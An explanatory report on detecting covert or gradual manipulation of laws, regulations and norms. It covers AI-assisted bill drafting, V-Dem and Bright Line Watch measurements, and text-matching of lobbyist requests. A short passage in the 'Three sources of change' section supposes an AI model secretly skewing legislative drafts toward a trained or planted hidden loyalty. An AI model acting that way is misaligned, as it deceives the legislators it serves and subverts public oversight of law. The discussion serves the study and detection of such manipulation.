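# Detecting Manipulation of Laws, Regulations and Norms by AI or by People Using AI

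## What governing rules are, how they change quietly and where AI comes in

Governing rules are the laws, regulations and norms that bind a society. Legislatures pass laws, while ministries and agencies write regulations, which fill in a law's details and bind people in much the same way. Norms have no official text. For example, no US statute requires a losing presidential candidate to concede, but the handover of power goes much more smoothly when the loser does.

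People change these rules all the time, mostly in the open. Detecting manipulation means finding the changes that someone makes covertly, or so gradually that few people notice. The problem is older than computers, but AI systems now help draft laws and regulations. The people who control those systems, or conceivably the systems themselves, could use that role to change rules without anyone else noticing.

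### Rules about making rules

Some governing rules determine how the others get made. Election law determines who sits in the legislature. The rules for courts determine who decides what a legal text means and whether it is valid. Emergency powers allow a government to act without asking the legislature first, and amendment procedures set how hard it is to change a constitution.

Governing rules matter more than other rules because changing them can also make the change harder to reverse. If a government passes an unfair tax, its opponents can sue, or they can campaign against the tax, win an election and repeal it. But if the government redraws electoral districts so that its opponents need far more votes to win, or packs the court that would hear the lawsuit, they have to challenge the change through the same elections or court that the government has altered. The government can then protect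 that change and whatever it does afterwards. Political scientists use the word "backsliding" for the step-by-step removal of democratic checks by people already in office, and much of it happens through changes to governing rules.

Early detection also matters more for governing rules. A tax loophole found five years late has lost the treasury five years of revenue, but the legislature can still close it. If outsiders take that long to find a change to the election rules, they may no longer have the means to undo it.

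### Manipulation and open lobbying

Manipulation means changing a rule while hiding who is behind it, what it does or how it passed. Any one of these is enough, whether or not the rule is a good one. An industry association that publishes a model bill, registers its lobbyists and testifies at the hearing is lobbying openly, even if the bill is bad and the association gets everything it wants. It would be manipulating if a friendly staffer slipped its paragraph into a thousand-page bill and nobody else could find out where the text came from.

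Outside authorship alone is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. Legal experts told NPR (*A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write*, 2026) that interest groups and industry lobbyists often write proposals that lawmakers adopt whole or nearly whole. Likewise, a clause written by AI is manipulation only if someone conceals something important about it.

Low-trace change is any change that leaves little public evidence because it is small, slow, technical or made without altering a text. It often overlaps with manipulation, but much of it is innocent, and some manipulation produces conspicuous changes, such as a prominent law with a hidden sponsor.

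### Four forms of gradual change

An institution can be transformed without any dramatic reform. The social scientists Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen, James Mahoney and Jacob Hacker studied how this happens in the 2000s, and their work distinguishes four forms of gradual change. They were explaining things like welfare states rather than covert action, and all four forms can occur innocently. The scheme is useful here because each form leaves a different kind of evidence.

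| Form | What happens | Example | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A new rule takes the place of an old one | In 1913 the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice of US senators to voters instead of state legislatures | Old text goes and new text appears, so comparing versions shows the change |
| Layering | Lawmakers add a new rule beside an old one that stays in force | A government keeps its public pension and adds tax-favoured private accounts, which draw better-off workers away | New text, but the old rule looks intact |
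| Drift | The world changes and the rule's text does not | The US federal minimum wage is a fixed dollar amount and buys less as prices rise | Nothing in the text; statistics show the effect |
| Conversion | Officials or courts put an existing rule to a new use | US courts applied the Sherman Act of 1890, a law against business monopolies, to labour unions | Nothing in the text; rulings, guidance and enforcement records show the new use |

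Drift and conversion leave the text of a law unchanged, so comparing every version of the statute book line by line will not reveal either. Drift can be deliberate even when nobody appears to have acted. A legislator who quietly blocks every bill to raise the minimum wage, for example, lowers its real value without signing anything. Conversion usually produces documents, such as a legal opinion or an internal memo, but the public may not see them for years.

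### The 2006 clause on US attorneys

In one American case, a small change to a rule went unnoticed at first and was later reversed. The rule concerned US attorneys, the federal government's chief prosecutors, one to a district. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them for four-year terms, and the president can dismiss them at any time. Under the older rule, the Attorney General could fill a vacancy by appointing an interim US attorney for 120 days, after which the district court chose someone to serve until the vacancy was filled permanently.

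President George W. Bush signed the renewal of the Patriot Act, the 2001 counter-terrorism law, on 9 March 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. One clause, which had little to do with terrorism, removed the limit on how long interim U.S. attorneys could serve, so the Attorney General's choice could stay in office indefinitely without a Senate vote.

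The clause appeared openly in the conference report, the document in which negotiators from the two chambers settle a bill's final wording, but who wanted it and why stayed hidden. A member of the House, in the Congressional Record (2007), said the clause was inserted anonymously, with no debate or hearing in either chamber, at the request of the Justice Department's top political appointees. Senator Patrick Leahy, in the Congressional Record (2007) for 15 February, also complained of "little transparency" in the final negotiations, but he added that his staff had objected at the time. So at least one senator's office knew about the clause before it became law and objected in private, without success.

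The clause came to light when the administration used it, dismissing a group of US attorneys and replacing them with interim appointees. Scott (2007), in *U.S. Attorneys Who Have Served Less than Full Four-year Terms, 1981-2006*, counted seven dismissals and noted that the controversy covered both the firings and the method of replacement. In the Senate debate on repeal, Charles Schumer thanked his colleague Dianne Feinstein for being the first to discover the provision, according to the Congressional Record. Journalists had also noticed it by 17 January 2007, a little over ten months after the signing. Marshall (2007), in *So who dropped that*, asked who had inserted it and named Senator Arlen Specter, acting at the Justice Department's request.

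The House passed its repeal bill on 26 March 2007, and the president signed the repeal on 14 June, according to *Interim Appointment of U.S. Attorneys*, a contemporary summary of the bill. The repeal restored the 120-day limit and the district court's role.

The Justice Department responded to its critics with a fact sheet, *United States Attorney Appointments*, which listed 15 people whom the president had nominated in the ordinary way since the clause took effect. Those nominations are evidence against the idea that the department meant to give up on Senate confirmation altogether, but weaker evidence against the narrower charge that officials wanted to avoid it in a few chosen districts.

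If the administration had used the clause only once or twice, for routine vacancies, the clause might have stayed law for a long time. Congress could also fix the problem easily once it knew, because the clause did not affect Congress's own elections or procedures. A covert change to those would have been harder to reverse.

### How much rule-drafting AI already does

Writing the 2006 clause did not require AI. Twenty years later, people routinely use AI in many of the places where rules are written, though the figures on its use need careful interpretation.

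The broadest figures come from a 2025 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, in which 44% of legislative staff reported using AI tools in their work, up from 20% a year earlier (Pluribus News, August 2025). Over the same period, the share of offices with a formal policy rose only from 20% to 23.5%, according to McNally in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation. The true level of use is probably higher than 44%, since the survey could count only people willing to admit it. But the question covered any use of AI, including research and summaries, so the share of staff who draft legal text with it is unknown.

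In Congress, the pressure falls on the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory language. In August 2026 Politico, citing interviews with eight current and former officials, reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office bills drafted with the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. One person who has advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing such drafts than they would writing the bills themselves.

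Politico also cited a 72% rise in requests to the office. This figure, from Burke (2025), *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, compares the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025 (5,623 requests) with the same days in 2023 (3,271). Burke did not attribute the rise to AI. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* used Burke's later testimony to show that the increase over the first 13 months was only 5.7%. Better evidence is Burke's statement to Congress in March 2026 that the office was bracing for AI to add to its workload, and that text from outside, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes much longer to review. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that either chamber had voted on.

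The office is also checking less than it could. In 2025 Burke announced a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and want no legal review. This is a sensible way to cut a backlog, but it also lets a draft from a chatbot or a lobbyist reach the House in proper form without any of the office's lawyers having considered what it does. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, described a similar worry in an interview for McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* She feared that lobbyists could hand AI-written language straight to a committee chair and that it could pass without any lawyer having read it. She knew of no case where this had happened.

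At present, people mostly discover by accident that AI helped write a text. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary whose first line included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A staffer had pasted in the chatbot's entire answer. Luna said the staffer had used AI for the summary but not for the amendment itself. Letting AI write the amendment would not have broken any House rule, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. House guidance forbids staff to let AI finalise legislation, but nobody the reporters asked could name a case where this had been enforced.

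Other uses are open. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a conservative group in the House, presented a budget plan made with the help of "Byrd Bot", an AI tool that the group built and publicly announced. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026), the tool generates legislation that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule. Bills that meet this rule can pass the Senate by simple majority, while most others need 60 votes. Here AI is used to fit legislation to a rule about how laws are made.

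Regulations may change faster than statutes because an agency can write them without a vote in Congress. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini model. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that producing a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the aim was to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than very good, and said "We're flooding the zone." At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The sample it produced looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking but, one employee recalled, lacked the regulatory text.

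Some of this may be salesmanship. Two senior federal technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a government-wide effort, and one called it "a marketing thing". But a staffer briefed on the work said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a tool at another department, the Treasury, that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Outside the United States, most reported uses involve supporting work rather than writing the legal text. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, found the Italian parliament using AI to group and summarise amendments and New Zealand's drafting office testing it on explanatory notes.

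McQue found that no US regulation limits the use of AI to write laws. In December 2026, California Assembly member Maggy Krell proposed a constitutional amendment that would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making. NPR reported that Krell did not explain how anyone would show that AI had done so.

### Three sources of change

AI can be involved in a quiet rule change in three different ways, and a method that detects one may not detect another.

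A minister, company or lobbyist with a hidden goal can use AI as a drafting tool. The 2006 clause would be an example if its sponsors had used a chatbot to write it. AI lets people draft more text faster, which matters most for microlegislation (small pieces of legal text that serve a narrow interest and often go unnoticed).

An AI system can also be the source of the manipulation. In that case, the person asking for a draft is honest, but the model skews the text towards a goal that it picked up in training or that somebody planted in it. A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the apparent principal, is a planted goal. AI companies have an interest in laws about AI, and Priestley called it a serious concern that a company could shape the output of models that legislators use to write those laws. Priestley had also asked models about the risks of AI and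 was surprised to get data showing that they were risky. That is mildly reassuring, but a model could answer such a question honestly and still skew a definition deep in a bill.

Rules can also change without anyone manipulating them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work and think. A state that depends on taxing its citizens has a reason to keep them reasonably content, but that reason weakens if the state comes to depend on taxing AI companies' profits instead. Organisations that keep humans involved lose ground to competitors that don't, so each hands a little more over to AI, and nobody has to intend the overall result. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence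 in others, because economic power brings influence over policy, which brings more economic power. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

This is a theoretical argument about the future, and what is known about Congress supports only its first steps. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, which summarises Politico's reporting, says that staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn an issue as deeply. There is also evidence of competitive pressure. People familiar with House operations told The Washington Post that the House had moved fast on AI partly to keep pace with the executive branch, and a press secretary in an office with strict limits complained that other offices had an unfair advantage. But members of Congress have always delegated.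 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them. If the intern understood the bill and the member never did, it isn't obvious how much human influence is lost when AI drafts it.

Gradual disempowerment is closer to drift than to manipulation, and it falls outside the definition above because nobody conceals anything. A society could be losing control of its rules even though a search for hidden authors or secret goals would find nothing.

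### Judging whether a change is suspicious

A baseline is a description of normal rule-making, used to judge whether a change is unusual. The House figures show why it must be chosen well. Demand for legislation had barely changed over 13 months, but someone who compared only the first 60 days of two Congresses would conclude that it had risen sharply. A monitor with a poor baseline will raise false alarms, and if it keeps updating its baseline while the rules slowly get worse, it will come to treat the worse state as normal.

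A false alarm is an innocent change that gets flagged as manipulation. AI drafting is likely to produce many candidates, because its typical mistakes look like deliberate manipulation. One person who works with the House drafting office described a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states only, which can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. The wording would be the same whether a chatbot made a mistake or somebody intended the exclusion. Humans make such mistakes too. In Estonia, Stokel-Walker reports, an AI checker built by a member of the public flagged flaws in draft legislation that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state some €2 million a month. The casinos' large gain would look damning to an investigator, but the prime minister described the flaw as the kind of error that AI could help parliament avoid.

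How seriously to take a warning depends on the base rate, the share of all rule changes that are manipulated. Nobody knows this share. If manipulation is rare, most of the changes that even a careful monitor flags will be innocent, because innocent changes are so much more common. The same warning deserves more weight in a country where officials often conceal their actions.

Detection lag is the time between a change and when outsiders notice it. It was about ten months for the US attorneys clause, although there was no lag for Leahy's staff, who were inside the negotiations. The lag for a clause in a statute is measured from the day the law takes effect, but drift has no such date, so it is hard to say even afterwards how long it went unnoticed.

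## The case for measuring how institutions behave

Drift and conversion do not change the text of a law, so some researchers track how institutions behave instead. They check whether courts rule against the government and whether the government obeys, whether agencies treat its supporters and critics alike, and whether the opposition can still win elections or get its views reported in the press. If this behavior changes while the laws stay the same, power has shifted, and someone should investigate how.

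The largest project of this kind is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but V-Dem explains that judging how far it does so takes people who know the country well. When V-Dem measures both the law and the practice, its indices rely mainly on the practice. Carey, Helmke and colleagues point out in *Searching for Bright Lines in the Trump Presidency* that democratic backsliding also tends to happen piecemeal, so they ask about many parts of democracy separately.

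This approach detects effects, whatever caused them. Experts can report that judges have lost their independence without knowing which clause, appointment or phone call caused the loss. For the same reason, the approach can't by itself identify manipulation. A government that openly weakens the courts lowers its score just as much as one that does so in secret.

### How V-Dem turns opinions into a score

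V-Dem starts by asking experts questions that each have an ordered set of answers. The answers to one question about election violence, for example, run from 0 (widespread violence) to 4 (peaceful). V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question for each country and year, and normally wants at least three of the five to be nationals or permanent residents of the country. Most are academics. They work separately and state how confident they are in each rating. V-Dem keeps their names secret, partly because some governments would have a reason to pressure them.

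One expert's "somewhat" may be another's "not really", so a plain average of five answers would be misleading. V-Dem's statistical model assumes that election violence has a true level on a continuous scale, which nobody observes directly. Each expert perceives that level with some error, then picks an answer according to personal thresholds. The model estimates the true level, the thresholds and each expert's reliability together. It adjusts for experts who are consistently strict and gives less weight to those whose answers look erratic compared with everyone else's.

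Comparing countries is harder because most experts rate only one country. Several hundred experts therefore rate at least one other country, and many also rate short descriptions of invented cases. Everyone who rates an invented case has the same facts, so any difference in their answers comes from their standards.

V-Dem publishes the model's median estimate along with a band that holds 68% of the probability. The band is wider when experts disagree or when there are few of them. The project treats two scores as different only if their bands don't overlap. Even if the model is right, the true value will lie outside the band about a third of the time.

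V-Dem then combines the answers into indices. The one its reports use most is the Liberal Democracy Index, which has two ingredients, each between 0 and 1. *E* measures elections and the freedoms they need. *L* is the average of three scores: how far courts constrain the executive, how far the legislature does, and how well the state respects equality before the law and individual liberty. The formula is

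LDI = 0.25 × *E*^1.585 + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *E*^1.585 × *L*

The last term multiplies the two ingredients, so checks on the executive count for more when the electoral score is higher. V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with perfect checks (*L* = 1) but an electoral score of only 0.5 gets 0.5 overall. If a country's electoral score stays at 0.8 while *L* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its index drops from about 0.72 to 0.54. V-Dem runs the calculation 900 times with different plausible values of the ingredients, so the final band reflects the experts' uncertainty.

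V-Dem's yearly scores are slow to show changes. Each score is an average weighted by days, so a change on 1 December affects only a twelfth of that year's figure, and the figures for 2025 came out in March 2026. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so a difference between the numbers printed in last year's report and this year's may be a correction rather than a real change.

### V-Dem's findings for 2025

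*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 that are becoming more democratic. It classifies 92 countries as autocracies, with 74% of the world's people, and 87 as democracies.

How bad the global decline looks depends heavily on how one averages the countries:

| Liberal Democracy Index, averaged by | Peak | Fall from peak to 2025 | 2025 level compared with the past |
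|---|---|---|---|
| Country (each counts once) | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Back to 1995 |
| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Back to 1978 |
| Size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

The report's headline finding, that democracy is back to its 1978 level, uses a population-weighted average, so India and the United States heavily influence the result. This average is a reasonable way to describe the average person's experience, but it is less useful for measuring how many governments are weakening the checks on their own power.

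The parts of a single country's score are more useful than any world average for detecting changes to governing rules. In the United States, the score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025 to its lowest point in over 100 years, while the electoral parts of the index stayed stable. For the first time in over 50 years, Nord and colleagues do not class the country as a liberal democracy. People who favour behavioural measures worry about this pattern, in which elections go on as before while the checks between elections weaken.

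But little of it was hidden. Newspapers covered the president's confrontations with Congress and the courts daily. The most common tactic among the 44 governments is media censorship, which 32 of them use and journalists tend to notice. V-Dem's scores are good evidence of large changes, but there is no evidence yet that they would detect small, covert ones.

### Watching norms

Norms can be monitored only by watching behaviour and opinion. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has surveyed other political scientists and the American public about US democracy since 2017. Its list of 35 democratic principles includes several that are mostly norms, such as that losing incumbents publicly concede defeat and that politicians compete without attacking their opponents' loyalty.

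Some of its earlier surveys asked how abnormal an event was. In March and April 2020, according to the University of Rochester, the experts described many of the actions of President Trump and his allies during his impeachment as abnormal. A questionnaire of this kind on the Apollo Surveys website gives vetoing a bill as an example of normal conduct and the Iran-Contra affair as an example of abnormal conduct, and it asks separately how important each event was. Separate ratings help someone monitoring norms find events that are both highly abnormal and highly important. They exclude cases such as a president's rude remark about a judge, which may be unheard of but have no consequences, or a large tax bill that has many consequences but breaks no norm.

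In the 2026 surveys, experts instead rate whether an event threatens or benefits democracy, and how seriously. This is a looser test, because an expert might call a policy a threat mainly out of dislike for it. Still, the experts do seem to distinguish between events. In Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026), 96% saw a threat in Trump's instruction to the Attorney General to prosecute his enemies, but only 54% saw one in the US and Israeli strikes on Iran.

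Some of the events on the list changed how a rule works in ways that would be hard to find in a statute book. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. According to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), nine in ten experts called the decision a threat, and 48% called it a serious or extraordinary one. Such protections can stay in a statute long after courts have stopped enforcing them. The appointment of US attorneys, the subject of the 2006 clause, also came up again when federal judges ruled that the administration had unlawfully appointed two of them, Lindsey Halligan and Alina Habba. The 2006 clause was new wording slipped into an act of Congress, but this dispute was over how officials had used the existing rules.

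Bright Line Watch also asks its experts to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. The average was 67 in November 2024, 53 in April 2025 and 60 in July 2026, when 568 experts took part. V-Dem's yearly data show a single drop between 2024 and 2025. The more frequent Bright Line Watch surveys show that nearly all of the drop came in the first months of 2025 and that ratings then levelled off. The group's latest survey, from October 2026, covers 492 experts. Bright Line Watch (2026) describes the trend since late 2025 as a partial rebound.

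A fast measure can also be noisy. On 3 January 2026, during one survey, US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Experts who answered before the raid gave an average score of 60, and those who answered afterwards gave 56. Yet when Bright Line Watch asked about the raid itself, the experts considered plenty of other recent events more dangerous for democracy. The raid may have reminded them of something that already worried them, or late respondents may have been more pessimistic to begin with. Either way, a four-point fall in a week is weak evidence that any rule has changed.

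The public's ratings are even harder to use as a warning sign, because people rate democracy higher when their own party holds the White House. Leaders also influence the answers. The share of Republicans who thought US elections were free of pervasive fraud fell from 50% in February 2025 to 25% in July 2026, while Trump repeatedly made unsupported claims of widespread fraud.

Public opinion is still worth tracking, because a norm depends partly on people minding when someone breaks it. American states normally redraw their electoral districts once every ten years. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew theirs early to gain seats, California Democrats responded in kind, and other states followed or considered it. Over the same months, public approval of the practice fell from 30% to 20%, and among Republicans from 52% to 34%. Politicians were breaking the norm more often while voters grew more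 attached to it, so a monitor that tracked only behavior or only opinion would have been misleading.

### Counting events

A monitor can define events in advance and check whether they occur, instead of asking for general impressions. In December 2025, Bright Line Watch and the forecasting platform Metaculus launched a list of this kind, the US Democracy Threat Index. Each event has written criteria for deciding whether it has happened, and forecasters estimate how likely it is. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events listed for 2025 and 2026 had occurred.

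The human forecasters missed two events that had already happened. They gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign too soon after active duty, although Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed in January to run for Congress. They gave a 13% chance that a company would receive a benefit worth over $100 million after donating at least $1 million to a group linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security had already awarded such a contract to the prison company GEO Group. AI forecasting systems found both cases, and Metaculus corrected the record. All the facts were public, but apparently nobody had compared them with the criteria.

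On four other questions, one or more of the same AI systems gave a high probability on the grounds that existing evidence might meet the criteria, but Bright Line Watch didn't find that evidence sufficient. One system, Preseen, gave a 98% chance that a state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the human forecasters gave 3%. Metaculus also had to cancel a question about mergers after the AI systems' evidence revealed a mistake in its wording. Counting events reduces the role of judgment, but people still have to judge whether the evidence meets the criteria.

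The Machine Learning for Peace project counts events on a larger scale, using software to find legal changes and civic events, such as protests and arrests, in news reports. News appears daily, so the counts can come out much faster than V-Dem's scores. But they depend on journalists. If a government frightens reporters into silence, the number of reported abuses may fall just as the real number rises. Changes that no reporter has noticed aren't counted, so a system like this could have picked up the 2006 clause only once the press wrote about it.

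### Are the experts too gloomy?

In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged the belief that democracy is declining worldwide. They looked at objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little sign of global backsliding over the previous decade. If leaders everywhere were tilting the rules in their own favour, we would expect them to lose elections less often.

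The gap between the two kinds of evidence has at least two possible explanations. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of all the news about democratic decline. Or leaders may have switched to subtler methods, which an expert can recognise but a simple count misses. Someone looking for covert changes would fear the second explanation, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to dismiss the objective data. Counts would be low whether leaders were hiding wrongdoing or doing nothing wrong.

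V-Dem's methods partly answer the charge of pessimism. The project has tested whether its experts' personal characteristics and opinions predict their ratings, and the only consistent pattern it found is that experts rating their own country are harsher. Its model also corrects for strict and lenient raters, but it does so by comparing experts with each other. If all five experts on a country became gloomier in the same years, they would still agree, and the model would correct little of the shift. Having experts rate invented cases as well helps only if gloomy experts also rate those more harshly.

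Bright Line Watch's experts have tended to predict more bad events than occur, and the group now adjusts their forecasts to allow for this. Their ratings of the present look less biased, because they can become more positive. Between September 2025 and early 2026, the share of experts who thought that the courts effectively limit the president rose from 18% to 32%, around the time that the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs. However, this is only limited evidence in a dispute about the whole world over a decade, because it covers one country over a few months.

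Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of average. If every country counts equally, V-Dem's own index has fallen by only 10% since 2012, which is not far from Little and Meng's picture of little change. The dramatic decline appears when countries are weighted by population. A flat world average is also compatible with steep declines in particular countries, which is where a monitor of governing rules would be looking. We don't yet know how much of the decline that experts report would show up in counts that require no interpretation. Until we do, a fall in expert ratings is a good reason to investigate a country, but it is weak grounds for accusing anyone.

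### More presidential power under the same laws

AI could greatly widen the gap between text and practice. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues that AI could concentrate power in the US presidency without any change to the law. He thinks a shortage of staff, time and information has often held presidents back. The Constitution depends on these limits but does not set them out, so it offers little protection once they are gone.

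Enforcement is the clearest example. The United States has far more rules than officials could enforce, so they choose their cases, and courts mostly refuse to review decisions not to act. If AI could detect every violation, a president could order agencies to pursue all of them and plausibly argue that this is what faithfully executing the law means. Congress often set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors would ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would produce much more punishment than Congress intended, even with no change to the text of the law. This would be drift caused by a steep drop in the cost of enforcement.

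Emergency powers could grow in a similar way. More than 40 national emergencies are in force in the United States, and courts usually defer to the president on them. The crises behind past emergencies eventually passed. Rozenshtein expects AI to give foreign attackers a permanent ability to threaten power grids and banks, which would justify permanent emergency measures, including surveillance that stays in place from one attack to the next.

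The lecture takes its title from an argument about presidential control. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the president should command everything the executive branch does. In practice, nobody can supervise nearly three million employees, and civil servants can delay or quietly resist. But officials could train a model on the president's speeches and orders and run every memo through it, so that a junior official drafting a rule on wetlands would get the president's presumed opinion on the subject. Rozenshtein gives a modest real example from 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign.

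Rozenshtein also expects that a government will be able to run secret military systems that act too fast for anyone to oversee, and to flood the public with personalised messages, since the First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech.

Most of this is a forecast based on invented scenarios, and the Supreme Court's later decisions only partly support it. *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the president more of the control he would have under the theory, but in *Trump v. Cook* the Court ruled against his attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor. Rozenshtein had also used Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power. The Court later ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority in imposing many of them, and he then announced a new temporary tariff of 15%. Courts can evidently still block a president's actions, though he may be able to try again under a different power.

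### What a monitor would have to count

If Rozenshtein is right, comparing legal texts will miss most of the change, and detecting it will require measuring how officials use the powers they already have.

Monitoring enforcement requires tracking whom an agency acts against as well as how many cases it brings. An agency that learns of 10,000 violations a year might act on 200 of them, or 2%. If it bought an AI system and started to act on 9,000, everyone would notice. But it could instead keep bringing 200 cases and direct 100 of them at organisations that have criticised the government. If those organisations committed only 500 of the violations, each of their violations would have a 20% chance of enforcement, compared with about 1% for everyone else's, and the published total would not change. To detect this, a monitor needs figures broken down by target and some estimate of how many violations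 each group commits. It also has to rule out innocent reasons, such as the critics' violations being more serious.

Most existing measures of fair enforcement are opinions. Bright Line Watch asks whether the law is enforced equally for all persons, and UCLA Law describes a survey in which legal experts reported serious stress on the even-handed application of rules. Counts are rarer, but the chief federal judge in Minnesota produced one, finding that the immigration agency ICE had disobeyed 96 court orders in the district in January 2026. This count is much closer to what a monitor needs because it specifies the agency, place and month, and others can check it. It would be more informative with a baseline, such as how many orders the agency received that month and how many it had disobeyed in earlier years.

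Emergency declarations are easier to count because presidents have to issue them publicly, but many are old and routine, so the number in force is a crude measure. It would be more useful to record which legal powers each declaration invokes, whether anyone has used those powers for that purpose before, and which systems stay in use after the crisis has passed. The last would be the hardest for outsiders to record.

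A monitor could also list the powers that officials hold but rarely use, with the date each was last used, and flag any that are used again or applied to a new kind of target. This would test directly for conversion. It would produce false alarms, since governments have good reasons to revive old powers in a pandemic or a war. It would also require knowledge of the law. For example, a monitor would have needed to know about the 2006 clause to see why the first interim US attorney to stay past 120 days should be flagged.

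Control inside the executive branch is the hardest thing to measure. Rozenshtein values friction from independent professionals and expert dissent, so one might count how often career lawyers object to a draft or political appointees overrule them. But agencies hold those records and seldom publish them. Even if they published them, a drop in objections could mean either that the drafts had improved or that an AI system had removed anything the president might dislike before lawyers saw the drafts.

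### Indices made for AI

A few people have tried to measure AI's political effects directly. One pilot index scores 27 countries on how vulnerable they are to backsliding that AI makes worse. It covers five areas: economic inequality, the information environment, splits among elites, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarisation. Denmark ranks first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6.

Only 29 of the index's 117 indicators are about AI. The other 88 measure the general health of a democracy, and the researchers included them so that authoritarian states would lose more points for the same level of AI capability. The ten best scores all belong to liberal democracies, as one would expect from this design. So far, the index may give readers little information that V-Dem doesn't.

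A country's rank also depends on how its scores are averaged. The researchers rescale each indicator to a common range and take a simple average of the five areas, so four good scores can make up for one bad one. A geometric average, which multiplies the five scores together and takes the fifth root, penalises a single bad score more heavily. A country that scored 80 in four areas and 20 in the fifth would get 68 under the simple average and about 61 under the geometric one. New Zealand, which does relatively badly on polarisation, falls from 10th place to 19th under the geometric average. Missing data carry no penalty up to a limit, which is a serious flaw in an index meant to help detect concealment, because a government can sometimes avoid a bad mark by not publishing a figure.

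The ranking mostly stayed the same when the researchers tried other technical choices, but it could still be measuring the wrong thing. Validating the index would mean showing that countries with low scores later lose more of their democratic checks as AI spreads, and it is too early to do that for a new pilot.

The website *Tracking AI Influence*, inspired by the theory of gradual disempowerment, gathers indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society and lists related news. This could help build a baseline for how fast organisations hand work over to AI. But more use of AI doesn't by itself mean that people have less say.

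Neither project yet covers the danger Rozenshtein describes. The pilot index originally defined the risk to state capacity as AI outpacing regulators, which leaves out a president using AI to run the executive branch. Its creators acknowledge the omission and say that such scenarios are hard to turn into indicators because so much depends on how a government uses AI.

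## The case for reading every text and tracing its authors

V-Dem's scores don't show which clause is behind a change or who wrote it. People who prefer to monitor texts argue that most rule changes consist of words, that computers can easily compare them, and that wording often shows where a passage came from. If a paragraph in a bill also appears in a trade association's letter to the committee, somebody probably copied it.

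This approach suits displacement and layering better than drift or conversion, which leave the text alone.

### Lobbyists' letters and senators' amendments

*Stealth Lobbying* (McKay 2022) uses this kind of evidence to study the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform also known as Obamacare. In 2009, members of the Senate Finance Committee offered 564 amendments to their chairman's draft, the Chairman's Mark. Some were narrow, such as one from Senator Charles Grassley that would have removed a fee on makers of medical devices.

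Amy McKay, a political scientist, also had the written requests of 866 groups. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, she used plagiarism-detection software to find senators' amendments that matched what groups had asked for. She then compared the results with campaign contributions, members' daily schedules and information about the fundraising events that lobbyists hosted. Groups that gave money to committee members did better on every measure:

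| Outcome for a group | Did not contribute | Contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its requests met in the chairman's draft | 22% | 41% |
| Share of its requests met in the committee's report | 26% | 43% |
| Predicted probability of getting an amendment it wanted | 7% | 26% |

The odds that a senator would offer something a group had requested were at least three and a half times greater if the group or its lobbyist hosted a fundraiser for that senator. For example, a 7% chance means odds of 7 to 93, and multiplying those odds by 3.5 gives a chance of about 21%.

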